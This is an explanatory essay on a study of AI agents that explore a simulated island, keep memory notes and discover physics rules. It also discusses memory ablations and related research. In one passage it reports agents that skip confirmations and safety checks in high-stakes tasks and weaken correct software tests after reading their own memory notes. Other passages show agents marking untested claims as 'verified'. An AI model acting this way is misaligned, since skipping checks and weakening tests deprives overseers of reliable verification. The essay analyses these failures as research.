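The agent returns with a third cube, steps onto the stack from the east and jumps. By its own figures, the jump clears the edge by 27 centimetres. The last step is to leave the third cube on top as a crown. Because the Spire is so narrow, the agent's body blocks any central spot, and the agent has to stand in the south-eastern corner and place the cube in the north-western one.

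Almost every step in the note records something the agent first got wrong or could easily have got wrong. The note gives positions to the nearest few centimetres and explains any instruction that looks arbitrary, so a later session has no reason to "simplify" the route by leaving out the second cube. Other entries in the same file are warnings about the agent's own programs. One program turns the body to face a chosen direction, and agent 9 measured that a half-turn can move the body about five metres, enough to walk it off a small platform.

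A note that looks this good can still leave a score unchanged or lower it. The researchers deleted some notes to find out how those notes affected scores.

### Deleting one belief at a time

The researchers chose three of the thirteen agents and one piece of knowledge in each agent's files. They erased every mention of it from both the semantic and the episodic file, then compared each edited agent with an intact copy. They had to edit both files because the episodic summaries also go into the prompt, and a single line about a discovery may reveal it.

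The three agents each had two versions, and each version had five one-hour runs at each of the four tasks, for a total of 120 runs. The tasks were to build as many five-cube towers as possible, get as many objects as possible onto the Spire, build the tallest single column, and throw a cube onto the Spire as quickly as possible without climbing any platform.

The researchers removed the note on rock-shattering from agent 2. Its average fell from six towers to two, the most that the twelve original cubes allow, and its scores on the other tasks did not change. The edited copies of agent 2 still had the rock and could have rediscovered the technique, as one of the 0-hour agents did in the same test. That agent built two towers, wrote that this was the maximum possible and declared the goal met. Then it went exploring, put the rock down, noticed a new cube, and finished the hour with five towers,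 trying for a sixth. The edited copies evidently had less luck. Without the note, they lacked both the technique and the knowledge that more than two towers were possible.

Agent 7 also knew about rock-shattering but was among the weakest tower builders in the 30-hour group. Its files contained the belief that the Place command cannot stack cubes reliably and that towers should be built by throwing. The command in fact works well, and when the researchers deleted the belief, agent 7 built significantly higher in the tallest-tower task. Cloos and colleagues don't explain how the agent came to distrust the command, but a few early "Occupied" messages could have caused this.

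On the project's web page, Cloos and colleagues mention an agent, presumably this one, whose "false superstition" about placing cubes cut its tower count by an order of magnitude. The deletion supports a narrower claim, because the improvement they report in the paper is in the height of one column.

The researchers removed the mid-jump throw, which agent 1 had worked out in its sixth hour, from the agent's notes. The agent still landed a cube on the Spire, but it took 19 minutes instead of the 60 seconds it had needed with the note. (The official score is the time left in the hour, so it fell only from 59 minutes to 41.) An ordinary throw from the ground falls just short of the top, so the agent must have found a substitute, perhaps by rediscovering the same technique.

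But the edited agent also got more objects onto the Spire than the intact one. Cloos and colleagues think that, without the throw, it went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower for the first object but more dependable for the rest. Unlike agent 7's belief, the deleted note was true, but the intact agent seems to have relied on throwing for a task where carrying worked better.

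### What five runs a side can establish

The researchers compared the versions with the Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the scores. Five runs of each version make 25 possible pairs of an intact run and an edited one. U is the number of pairs in which one version scored higher, with a tie counting as half. If the deletion has no effect, U should be near 12.5.

In that case it is also pure chance which five of the ten ranks belong to the edited version. There are

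10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

ways to choose them, all equally likely. Only one of them puts the edited runs in the bottom five places, and only one puts them in the top five. A two-sided test counts both, so the smallest possible p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the deletion does nothing, is 2/252, or about 0.008. Leaving ties aside, the next values are as follows.

| Pairs that go against the trend, out of 25 | Two-sided p-value |
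|---|---|
| 0 | 2/252 = 0.008 |
| 1 | 4/252 = 0.016 |
| 2 | 8/252 = 0.032 |
| 3 | 14/252 = 0.056 |

One version has to win at least 23 of the 25 pairs to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. With five runs, a real but moderate effect would often miss it. When the paper describes agent 2's other three scores as unchanged, it means the test found no difference, though small ones may well exist.

Three edits and four tasks also make twelve comparisons. If none of the edits had any effect, each test would still give a p-value below 0.05 in 8 cases out of 252, and twelve independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.004. A test with five runs a side cannot reach that threshold even if every edited run does worse than every intact one, though a test with six runs a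 side could.

Still, chance is a poor explanation of the results as a whole. If the edits had no effect, twelve tests should yield about 0.4 false alarms on average, but the paper describes four changes. Three of them are also predictable from the deleted text: without rock-shattering, the agent builds fewer towers; without its distrust of placing, it builds higher; and without the mid-jump throw, it takes longer to throw something onto the Spire. The researchers report no control in which they deleted an equally long but irrelevant passage. Agent 2's steady scores on the other tasks partly make up for that, because those scores should have fallen too if the editing had simply damaged the files.

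It is much less clear how far the results extend to other agents. The researchers picked three agents whose notes seemed likely to give an informative test. They note that the five runs repeat one agent's history rather than covering five separate ones. The p-value for agent 2 indicates only how strong the evidence is that this passage mattered in this file. Agent 3 may have described the rock differently, or had other notes that would have led it back to the technique within minutes.

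### Why a false note lasts

Agent 12 never climbed anything because of one bad measurement. In its first hour, it measured the height of its jump as two centimetres. Jumps are over quickly, so the agent probably read its position after landing. It recorded the figure as "verified" and added that jumping was "useless for climbing real obstacles". Its later notes called climbing "a dead end" and advised its future self not to "waste time trying to walk onto mesas", the island's platforms.

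A single well-timed jump would have refuted all this with almost no effort. But an agent that reads at the start of every hour that jumping is a waste of time has no reason to jump, so twenty-nine hours later the note looks as solid as ever. The template's rule about replacing disproven beliefs doesn't help if nobody tests the belief. Its rule about stating what would refute a note might have helped, but it applies only to a "hypothesis", and agent 12 had chosen the wrong label.

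Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this self-reinforcing error. Their example is an agent whose requests to some online service time out a few times. It stores the conclusion that the service has failed, avoids it from then on, and so never learns that the trouble was temporary. They blame the habit of storing a single conclusion and throwing the alternatives away. In their own system the agent keeps several candidate conclusions, each with a probability. When new evidence of strength *e* supports a conclusion with probability *p*, the probability becomes

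1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*),

up to a ceiling of 0.99. A conclusion at 0.6 that receives evidence of strength 0.5 rises to 0.8. Evidence for a rival conclusion cuts it to 0.25. At the next decision the agent sees all the candidates with their probabilities, and it may think the unlikely one worth a try.

The system had the best average results on two benchmarks, one about long conversations and one about household tasks described in text. It probably would not have solved agent 12's problem. It stores only conclusions that some observation has supported, and there would have been no second possible conclusion to store until agent 12 suspected its own timing.

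An agent may keep a false memory even after seeing evidence against it. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory places it in a bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance, when it is actually observing a kitchen and an empty pot. One update corrected the room but not the pot. After several more observations of an empty pot, the memory was still wrong about the pot, and the error about the room had returned. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes the underlying fault as an agent assuming, without checking, that its memory is accurate.

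The Ekos sometimes corrected themselves. Agent 9 tried placing the rock again an hour after recording it as impossible, and that is how it got up the Spire. In its seventh hour, agent 1 paused to watch the simulation's clock. The numbers looked implausible, so it measured them properly and found 62 steps a second, not the 600 in its notes. It then doubted its other "verified" figures. It walked east and south at full speed, then jumped once on the spot and corrected the jump height in its file, a check that would have taken agent 12 a few seconds.

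In its twenty-second hour, Agent 10 believed it had learned to juggle two cubes, recorded the technique and built a monument to it. Then it ran a longer trial and counted fifty successful rounds in 2.4 seconds, although a thrown cube takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. Its program had been grabbing the cubes again before they left its reach. The agent worked out the correct timing, managed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds and rewrote the technique in its semantic memory file.

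The agent could not delete its earlier summary, which announced that it had "CRACKED" the juggle, because the episodic file allows only additions. Every later prompt therefore includes that summary, with the correction some lines below it. Keeping the history is honest, but in the next session the agent has to work out which of the two entries to trust.

An agent can also relearn a deleted error from its old records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction. A faulty rule influences what an agent does, the agent records what it did, and when it later reviews its records for lessons, it may derive the same rule again. Deleting the rule leaves those records in place. The evidence for the full cycle is a statistical association between earlier and later faulty rules, which is consistent with the cycle but doesn't prove it.

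Agent 7's log presumably had many entries about thrown towers. The researchers removed its distrust of the Place command from both files, and each test lasted only an hour, so the agent had little time to relearn it. Nobody has tested whether the corrected agent would come to distrust the command again after another thirty hours on the island.

### Files that only grew

Both memory files grew at a roughly constant rate over the thirty hours, faster for some agents than for others. The agents rarely deleted anything. The template included an instruction to merge and reorganise as the semantic file got longer. Since that whole file goes into the prompt, the agents had more to read at the start of each session than the one before. Cloos and colleagues list keeping the files to a manageable size as an open problem.

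Free-form notes become harder to maintain as they accumulate, according to the summary of earlier work in *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026). Some go out of date, some repeat or contradict others, and a large collection is hard to check. The island returned to the same state every hour, so the agents' notes did not go out of date, and any false belief in the files had been false from the beginning. Most working agents operate in environments that change. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem, with 400 scenarios in which a later event makes an earlier memory invalid without an explicit statement that it has done so.

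Heavy pruning is also risky. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which introduced the widely used note-keeping method ACE, describes two ways rewriting can go wrong. In "brevity bias", summaries get shorter and lose the details that made them useful. In "context collapse", repeated rewriting gradually erodes the content. Agent 9's route, for example, would be of little use without the coordinates and the second cube, because only the advice to climb the Spire with the help of the rock would remain.

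Keeping the good notes and dropping the bad ones would be better, but someone or something has to tell them apart. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried several policies on three agents that store past cases and consult the most similar ones. They ran most of the experiments on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The figures are percentages of tasks completed correctly.

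| Task | Keep the initial memory only | Store everything | Store what a model approves | Store what matches the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about health records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| Planning a car's path | 40.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 50.9 |
| Recognising network attacks | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

On the first two tasks, storing everything was clearly worse than never learning anything new. The agents tended to copy whichever past case resembled the present one, including its mistakes, and they then stored the copy as another case. The best policy was to compare each result with the correct answer before storing it. An Eko has no correct answers to compare with. It approves its own notes, so it is most like the agents in the third column of figures.

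*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are bad at writing useful notes. The researchers had agents write down lessons with ACE, then compared scores with and without these notes. In one setting, where the agent operates a set of apps, it scored 78.4 without notes. The researchers ran the same note-writing procedure three times on the same tasks in different orders, and the agent scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three sets of notes. In the worst case they saw, the notes lowered the agent's score by 69.6 points.

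The harmful notes looked harmless. One told the agent always to supply an explicit answer when it finished a task, but many of the tasks expected no answer. With rules of this kind in the prompt, the agent gave an answer in 69 per cent of such cases, compared with 37.5 per cent without them. The agent had marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful, because it could see that it had followed the rule but not what would have happened without it.

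Their remedy resembles the MIT researchers' memory edits, on a larger scale. They sort the lessons into eight blocks by topic and, in every practice task, randomly decide for each block separately whether to show it to the agent. They measure a block's effect by subtracting the average score of the runs without it from the average of the runs with it, so one series of runs is enough to measure all eight. Keeping only the blocks that help, and using fresh practice tasks to choose among several sets of notes, raised average success to 66.9, compared with 55.5 for all the notes and 54.1 for none. When the agent chose by its own judgement, the average was 53.8, slightly worse than with no notes.

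An exploring agent could not use this method directly, because it requires practice tasks with scores, and free exploration provides neither. An Eko might invent its own tests, as agent 1 did with its clock, but it would still have to guess which tasks would come later. The mid-jump throw helped agent 1 at one task and held it back at another, so without knowing the task, agent 1 could not have determined by measurement whether the note about it was worth keeping.

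Wang and colleagues propose not storing lessons at all. Their agent keeps records of its actions and their results, derives advice from them when a task arrives, and discards the advice afterwards. Discarding the advice beat storing it in all four settings where they compared the two. One model succeeded at 54.7 per cent of household tasks when the advice was discarded and 26.7 per cent when it was stored, while a stronger model succeeded at 96.0 and 92.7 per cent. The Eko template has the opposite emphasis, with a short diary and a carefully maintained file of techniques, so an agent in a later session may have too little detail about agent 12's first jump to see what went wrong. However, Wang's agents had assigned tasks and a record of success or failure, and the smaller gap for the stronger model suggests that storing advice may do less damage as models improve.

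But notes can mislead stronger models too. *The Memory Trap* (Liang and Fernández Fisac, 2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Opus and Fable models and GPT-5.6, with and without memory from harmless earlier sessions. After users had asked agents to skip confirmations during minor coding chores, the agents skipped confirmations and checks in high-stakes simulated tasks. In another experiment, agents had legitimately repaired outdated software tests, and their notes about the repairs led them to weaken correct tests. Some of the notes were too general, while in other cases the agent applied a properly limited note too widely.

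Cloos and colleagues suggest instead that several agents share their discoveries, since each agent seems to make its own mistakes and some recorded no false beliefs at all. Twelve of the thirteen had a note on how to jump onto a platform, so agent 12 would have seen the correction at once. Sharing can also spread errors, and *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports that all the models it tested were vulnerable to false beliefs. The other agents could easily outvote a mistake that only one of them had made. But all thirteen Ekos run on the same model, so a mistake that this model is prone to make would appear in several files and look like agreement.

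## How the agents discovered and tested a rule of the island's physics

Some of the agents' notes correctly described a physical rule that the island's designers did not know. A thrown object keeps part of the thrower's motion, which is why the mid-jump throw works. Cloos and colleagues used agent 1's transcript and notes to reconstruct how it discovered this, then compared its explanation with the source code.

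### A throw that went too high

In its fourth hour, agent 1 threw a cube straight up from the ground at full speed, and the cube's centre reached 19.55 metres. That is slightly too low to land on the Spire, whose top is at 20 metres, because a cube lying there has its centre at 20.375 metres. To land there, the cube must also travel sideways, which leaves less speed for the climb.

Two hours later, the agent tried throwing during a jump. It picked up a cube, sent the jump command, waited 0.20 seconds and threw straight up at full speed. It expected a peak of about 26 metres, roughly the height of a standing throw plus that of a jump. The cube reached 32.24 metres, and the agent wrote, "There's a 6m discrepancy I don't fully understand."

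The agent first checked whether it was wrong about how high it could jump. It jumped holding the cube, and its body peaked at 9.06 metres and the cube at 12.56. This corrected a figure it had remembered but did not explain the extra six metres.

The agent then guessed that the cube had taken on some of its body's upward velocity, as a ball does when someone throws it from a moving car. This is school physics that Claude Opus 4.7 must have met many times in training, so the test was more impressive than the guess. Repeating the same throw couldn't have tested the idea, because a higher starting point and an upward-moving thrower both raise the peak. The agent decided to throw while falling instead. Its body would still be off the ground, so if only the starting height mattered, the cube should again go higher than in a standing throw. If the cube took on the body's velocity, the fall would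 reduce its upward speed. Before trying it, the agent wrote that "throwing AFTER apex (during fall) should give a lower peak".

The agent changed the delay to 0.35 seconds, and the cube peaked at 16.27 metres. A higher starting point cannot explain why this peak was more than three metres below that of the standing throw.

In its seventh hour, the agent varied the delay to find the best moment for a throw.

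| Hour | Delay between jump and throw (seconds) | Peak of the cube (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No jump | 19.55 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 32.24 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 16.27 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 43.95 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 32.28 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 30.19 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 26.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 24.39 |

The two throws at 0.20 seconds differ in height by two metres. These are the delays that the agent's program requested, and the real ones probably varied a little. An error of 0.02 seconds would be enough to explain the difference, since the throw at 0.18 seconds went as high as the first one at 0.20.

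At 0.22 seconds the peak was close to the 26 metres that the agent had originally predicted from height alone, so the body was probably near the top of its jump and barely rising or falling. If so, a whole jump lasts about half a second, which fits the guess that agent 12 measured its two-centimetre jump after landing.

Agent 1 recorded the rule in its semantic memory file and called a delay of 0.10 seconds "OPTIMAL", although that was the shortest delay it had tried and the peaks were still climbing steeply as the delay got shorter. Some trials had also failed because the agent had not managed to pick up the cube or jump.

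After the next reset, the agent tested whether the gain from jumping would simply add to the height of a raised platform. It rebuilt a platform, predicted a peak of about 54 metres and measured 62.03. The agent could use the stored rule to design a new experiment, but its prediction was about eight metres too low.

### The rule in the code

The script for the island sets the velocity of a thrown object as follows:

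*v* = *s* × *d* + 6 × *u* + 0.35 × *b*

Here *v* is the object's velocity as it leaves the agent's hands, and *s* is the speed the agent asked for, in metres per second, up to the limit of 10. The arrows *d* and *u* both have length one, with *d* pointing in the direction of the throw and *u* pointing straight up. The velocity of the agent's body at the moment of the throw is *b*. Every thrown object therefore gets an extra 6 metres per second upward, plus 35 per cent of the body's velocity.

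For a throw straight up from a standing position, *b* is zero, so the cube leaves at 10 + 6 = 16 metres per second. If gravity on the island is the same as on Earth, 9.8 metres per second squared, the cube rises by

16² / (2 × 9.8) = 13.1 metres.

An agent standing on the ground holds a cube at a height of 6.05 metres, which gives a calculated peak of 19.1 metres. Agent 1 measured 19.55 metres, so the assumption about gravity must be roughly right for cubes.

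The same calculation gives a rough speed for the agent's body. To reach 43.95 metres, the cube must have left at 25 to 27 metres per second, depending on how high the agent was when it let go. The throw supplied 16 metres per second of that, and the remaining 9 to 11 were 35 per cent of the body's velocity, so the agent was rising at between 25 and 32 metres per second. Under Earth's gravity, a body with that speed would rise at least another 30 metres, but an agent's jump reaches only about six and a half metres. The simulation evidently slows a jumping body much more sharply than a flying cube, which is why a tenth of a second makes such a difference to the throw.

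Agent 1 found the kind of rule at work but did not measure the 35 per cent. Agent 9 got the percentage wrong, writing that a block "fully inherits" the thrower's velocity, as it would outside the simulation, and marked the note as verified.

Agent 9 had also tested a throw at the very low speed of 0.3 while falling, but it must have misjudged either its own speed or the height at which it let go. It recorded a downward speed of about 5 metres per second and a peak below the point of release. The throw and the fixed push together give the cube 6.3 metres per second upward, so even if the cube took on the full speed of the fall, it would start out rising and peak above the point of release. The conclusion that falling weakens a throw is still correct.

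### A rule nobody asked for

The designers had put rock-shattering on the island for agents to find, but they had not planned the mid-jump throw. They described the world in general terms to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, running on GPT-5.5. Codex wrote the script and added the term for the body's velocity, which the description hadn't mentioned. Cloos and colleagues learned of the technique from the task of throwing a cube onto the Spire, which they had expected to be out of range from the ground.

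The thirteen agents in the main experiment couldn't read the island's script, so they had to infer the rule from where the cubes went. In some early runs, before the researchers sealed off the source code, agents had read it. The designers could also have learned of the rule by reading their own script, so it was not hidden from everyone.

The seven agents that recorded the mid-jump throw may not have understood why it works. An agent could use the technique without any explanation, or believe that it works only because the throw starts from higher up. The researchers therefore searched the transcripts and notes separately for agents that had explained it. To count, an agent had to state that velocity passes from the body to the object, and to have run a test that ruled out the higher starting point or the ride upward before release as the explanation. Six agents met this standard. The counts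 of seven and six come from different procedures and overlap, so they cannot be added together.

Agents 2 and 13 reached the right explanation in their fifth hour, agent 1 in its sixth, and agents 9 and 10 in their thirteenth. Agent 5 suggested it in its sixth hour, abandoned it, and confirmed it only in its twenty-third.

None of the twenty-six agents running on two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, made the discovery. They had only ten hours, but three of the thirteen Opus agents had made it within that time. If three of the thirty-nine agents were picked at random, all three would be Opus agents about 3 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the models differ, but it rests on very few discoveries.

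When the researchers later set the task of throwing a cube onto the Spire, more than half of the 0-hour agents failed within the hour, compared with three of the thirteen 30-hour agents. Deleting the technique from agent 1's files made its throw much slower, so the note was useful. But at least three agents succeeded without having recorded the technique. They may have discovered it during the test or found another way. Standing on two stacked cubes, for example, should lift an ordinary throw to about 21 metres.

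### Fifty rounds in 2.4 seconds

Agent 10's false juggling record began when the agent tried to fix an earlier failure. It had thrown two cubes about a tenth of a second apart, caught the first, and tried to put it down before catching the second. Putting it down took about 0.15 seconds, and by then the second cube had fallen past. The agent's new program threw each cube up again immediately after catching it, instead of putting it down.

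The program reported success in all ten rounds. It checked for each cube every 0.04 seconds, and each catch had succeeded on the first check. The agent concluded from this that the technique was "bulletproof".

The fault caused the instant catches. The program waited 2.5 seconds after the opening throws, so the first pair of catches was real, but it did not wait after later throws. A cube stays within the agent's reach for about 0.08 seconds after a throw, and the program picked it up again within that time. The server correctly reported that the throws and pickups had worked, but the program counted these messages without checking whether a cube had gone up and come down in between.

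The agent next tried to juggle three cubes, but they drifted too far away. It then ran its fifty-round trial with two cubes to see whether "any latent failure mode" would appear. All fifty rounds finished in less time than a single throw takes. The agent immediately saw that this was impossible, and realised that most of its original ten rounds must have been false too.

It then added a pause of 1.4 seconds between rounds, completed one round and missed the next catch. Under the rule in the code and Earth's gravity, a cube thrown at full speed is almost at its highest point after 1.4 seconds, nearly 13 metres above where it started. With a pause of 2.4 seconds, it completed its ten real rounds. The program now had to check for the first cube about thirteen times before catching it, which showed that the cube had really been away. It still caught the second cube on the first check, but this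 time the catch was real, because that cube was coming down just behind the first.

The agent's figure of 2.6 seconds for a single throw was probably a little low. A round in the successful attempt took 3.07 seconds on average, and under the rule in the code, a cube takes slightly more than three seconds to come back within reach. Either figure is enough to catch the error, because both rule out fifty rounds in 2.4 seconds. Fifty real rounds would have taken about two and a half minutes, and the agent stopped at ten.

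### The ring that seemed to fly

An agent also mistakenly concluded that the golden ring had an aerodynamic advantage because its stable shape kept it from tumbling. The agent had noticed that the ring seemed to travel farther than other objects.

The island has no air, so a thrown object's shape can't give it lift. Outside a simulation, this would be a reasonable guess. *Robotic Boomerang Throwing via Model-Based Release Design* (2026) describes how lift can continue to affect the path of an aerodynamic object after it leaves the thrower's hand. The island's formula for a throw also doesn't include shape, so a ring and a cube thrown with the same command leave at the same velocity. Cloos and colleagues traced the apparent advantage to a comparison of unlike measurements. Throwing both objects from the same spot would probably have exposed the error within a minute.

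The false explanation of the ring and the true explanation of the mid-jump throw both resemble ordinary physics, which the model had already learned. Codex had built only one of these effects into the island, and an agent could find out which only by testing. Agent 1 looked for a case where its explanation and the obvious alternative predicted different results, but the agent with the ring accepted an explanation that fitted what it had seen.

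Agent 9 was similarly hasty about the rock. It threw one cube at it at a speed of 3, less than a third of the maximum, and the cube came to rest on top without moving the rock. The agent concluded from this that thrown blocks cannot move the rock, marked the conclusion as verified, and added that any structure resting on the rock was safe from stray throws. One slow throw is weak evidence for this, though it may well be true.

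### The agents as experimenters

Cloos and colleagues compare Eko to an "artificial scientist". They borrow the idea from developmental psychologists, including Alison Gopnik, who have likened children's exploratory play to scientific inquiry. Preschool children test guesses about causes and sometimes set things up to tell one possible cause from another.

Agent 1's falling throw fits this description well. So does the behaviour of an agent that reached a ledge it had thought too high. It removed one of the blocks it had stood on, repeated the manoeuvre, and used the two different outcomes to estimate how high it could climb. In both cases the agent could have moved on after succeeding, and nobody had asked it for an explanation.

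The comparison with children has an obvious weakness. Unlike a preschooler investigating falling objects, Claude Opus 4.7 already knew physics and had a good idea of what an experiment looks like. It had to work out which parts of that knowledge applied on the island. That ability is useful because new environments seldom follow the textbook exactly, but it differs from forming the concept of velocity for the first time.

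Cloos and colleagues credit the agents with curiosity, initiative in experimenting and a capacity for abstraction, but find them less reliable at distinguishing what the evidence establishes from the mechanism they imagine behind it. The cases support this assessment. The agents did best when a result contradicted a number they already trusted, such as the expected 26 metres or the duration of a throw. They were more likely to write "verified" and stop testing when a result seemed to confirm a plausible explanation.

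However, these are selected cases, and the researchers say they chose agent 1's discovery to illustrate scientific reasoning. The cases show that an agent can run a good experiment without being told to, but not how often it does. Counting the experiments on the activity timelines would not help much, because the researchers use "experiment" for episodes in which an agent states a hypothesis, tests it systematically and records a discovery. A careless test that led to a wrong conclusion might not be counted.

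A better measure would be the proportion of physics claims the thirteen agents marked as "verified" that match the source code. It would show how far a later session, or another agent, could trust the label. The researchers have published the transcripts and memory files, and they have already done this kind of check for the mid-jump throw.

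## How much the instructions and the model shaped the behaviour

Nearly everything the agents did on the island, from the constellations to the throwing experiments, came from one model working under one set of instructions. Those instructions describe the agent as curious and easily bored, and an automatic message asked it to go on whenever it stopped, so it was hardly undirected. Amit Katwala raised this objection in *MIT Technology Review*, in an article that also appeared in Chinese as RFID世界网's *AI独处30小时会自创游戏* (2026). Katwala granted that nobody had explicitly told the agents to invent games, but thought the set-up did a lot to push them towards human-like behaviour. The agents also often stood idle until the next automatic message arrived.

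Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies exploration in children and AI, was impressed by the work but had a similar doubt. She told Katwala that behaviour alone can't show whether the models are really playing or are trying to comply with the prompt and imitating people.

SOUL.md names no activity, but it could have produced the games and drawings indirectly. Language models are good at continuing a story in character, and a witty, curious, easily bored castaway would be expected to make up games. The file also gives the agent a reason to switch activities, and this switching does much to make the thirty hours look varied.

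### Five runs with almost no instructions

Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more agents for thirty hours without SOUL.md. They kept Claude Code, Opus 4.7 and the island, but cut their own part of the system prompt to two short sentences and a command. The sentences give the location of the agent's folder and mention that the folder persists across sessions, and the command downloads the description of the island's interface.

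Five agents were given a shorter prompt that didn't name them or describe them as beings living in a world of their own. It also left out the request to take on a persona, the reminders to keep the memory files in order and the explanation of the automatic reply. Judging by what the agents recorded in their files, the researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities between these five and the original thirteen.

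This is a good reply to the part of the objection about SOUL.md. If the curious persona had been the main reason the agents climbed, built and drew, they should have done much less after it was removed. Most of the inclination seems to have come from Opus 4.7 itself. The reply is weaker evidence of what an agent does with no direction at all, because several other influences stayed in place.

The two memory templates were for recording techniques and a log of events, so an agent that stood still for the hour would have had nothing to enter. They were written for an agent that tries things, gets them wrong and finds out why, and the semantic template includes advice for when the agent is "struggling with something".

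The automatic messages apparently stayed too, since the researchers describe all other settings as unchanged, so Katwala's second complaint remains untested. The experiment needs some message of this kind, but the wording could change. "Just continue doing whatever you want to do" suggests to the model that it wants something. A message such as "The session is still open" would keep the software running with less influence on the model, and comparing the two would show how much the wording matters.

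The measure is also rather lenient. The researchers used a list of twenty activities and techniques and gave an agent a mark for each one its final memory file recorded it trying. An agent that bowled once in thirty hours got the same mark as one that bowled every afternoon, and thirty sessions left plenty of time to try most things once. If SOUL.md made the agents more persistent, or more willing to invent variations of old games, the marks would not show it. The researchers also published hour-by-hour timelines for the five agents, but they drew their conclusion from the range.

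The full prompt reminds the agent to record its experiences, and the reduced prompt does not. If the five agents given the reduced prompt kept poorer notes as a result, the measure would undercount what they did. They still showed no clear deficit, which works in the study's favour.

Five runs are too few to detect even a large change in any single activity. Eight of the thirteen original agents reached the top of the Spire. Suppose that removing the instructions had cut this to one in five. Together the two groups would then contain nine climbers and nine non-climbers. If the instructions made no difference, every way of choosing five agents out of eighteen would be equally likely to be the group without SOUL.md, and there are

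18! / (5! × 13!) = 8,568

such choices. In 2,520 of them, the group of five contains at most one climber or at most one non-climber, so a split at least this uneven would arise by chance 29 per cent of the time. Nobody could distinguish a fall from 62 to 20 per cent from luck. Only if none of the five had reached the top would the p-value drop below 0.05, to 0.036.

The total range of activities is easier to test, because each agent contributes a count of up to twenty instead of a single yes or no. If all five had recorded fewer activities than any of the thirteen, the result would have been very unlikely to occur by chance. The experiment could therefore have revealed a collapse in the range, and there was none, but it could easily have missed a modest narrowing.

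### The same instructions with other models

The researchers also changed the model while keeping the same instructions, SOUL.md and the full system prompt. They ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, each for thirty hours.

| Model and coding assistant | Agents | SOUL.md and full prompt | Range of recorded activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 13 | Yes | Wide |
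| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 5 | No | No clear difference from the thirteen |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 5 | Yes | Much narrower |
| Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code | 5 | Yes | Much narrower |

Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. None of the Kimi agents recorded laying a pattern on the ground, which Opus agent 12 did in nearly every session. Only one agent recorded reaching the Spire. These runs used the same description of a curious, easily bored explorer and the same request to continue, so those words alone are not enough to produce the behaviour. Together with the runs without SOUL.md, this is the study's best evidence against the idea that the persona was mainly responsible for the behaviour. It also shows that five runs and a list of twenty activities can reveal a large difference.

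Part of the gap could come from note-keeping, because the list includes only what an agent wrote down, and the GPT-5.5 agents' files grew more slowly. But the timelines, which the researchers derived from the transcripts, also show a difference in behaviour. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing their files than the Claude agents did, and less of it acting on the island.

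Editing files is a fairly literal response to the prompt. In their part of it, the researchers don't tell the agent to explore, but they do ask it to keep its folder "clean and well organized", to read the files at the start and to revise them periodically. A model that gives more weight to concrete requests than to a character sketch could reasonably spend an hour tidying. GPT-5.5 may work this way, but that is only a guess. Tidying and drawing a butterfly can both count as following the prompt, so Yiu's suggestion that the agents were just following it doesn't explain why one agent tidies and another draws.

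The differences in the agents' behaviour may not come from the model alone, because the coding assistant changed along with it. Codex and Kimi Code have their own tools and built-in instructions, which the researchers did not change. If Codex's instructions emphasised finishing a job and reporting back more, for example, an agent with no job might stop sooner, whichever model it ran on. Running the same model in both assistants would separate the two causes, but the researchers did not do this, so their results compare combinations of model and assistant.

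The results from the thirteen Sonnet 4.5 and thirteen Haiku 4.5 agents make the model itself a likelier cause. They scored much lower than Opus 4.7 on the researchers' measures of play, even though all three models come from the same developer and presumably ran in the same assistant. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are smaller and older, so their scores may reflect general ability as much as any tendency to explore. It is hard to say which of these explains the GPT-5.5 runs, but that model was strong when the researchers used it, so a lack of skill is not an obvious reason for resting.

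The researchers also did not run GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 without SOUL.md. The file made no clear difference to Opus 4.7, but a model less inclined to explore might depend on it more. The GPT-5.5 agents, for example, might have rested all day without it.

### What the objection leaves untouched

The researchers ran the later tests only with Opus 4.7. The newcomers had the same SOUL.md and system prompt as the experienced agents, so those instructions can't explain the difference in scores. Isola made a similar point to Katwala, arguing that the surprising things the system did were causally linked to its later skill.

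But the objection does affect what one can conclude from those scores. They show that thirty hours with a curious persona, note-taking templates and regular encouragement left Opus 4.7 with useful notes. The researchers report no test scores for the five agents without SOUL.md, so the persona may have contributed to the gain even if it hardly affected the range of activities. Bowling goes on the list even if an agent tries it only once, but an agent that persists until it has a reliable method is more likely to write down something useful for a later task.

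The researchers report no such scores for GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 either. A narrow range of activities isn't necessarily poor preparation. Two of the four tasks were about building towers, and an agent that spent thirty hours only stacking cubes might have done very well at them. The GPT-5.5 agents seem less likely to have done well, since only one of them recorded a tower, but this is an inference from their files.

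### Agents left running elsewhere

Other researchers have also found that models differ when nobody gives them a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran agents on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, eighteen runs in all. The agents had a lasting memory and received their own output as feedback, but had no simulated body. They settled into one of three patterns: carrying out projects over many cycles, methodically investigating their own thought processes, or developing theories about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every run.

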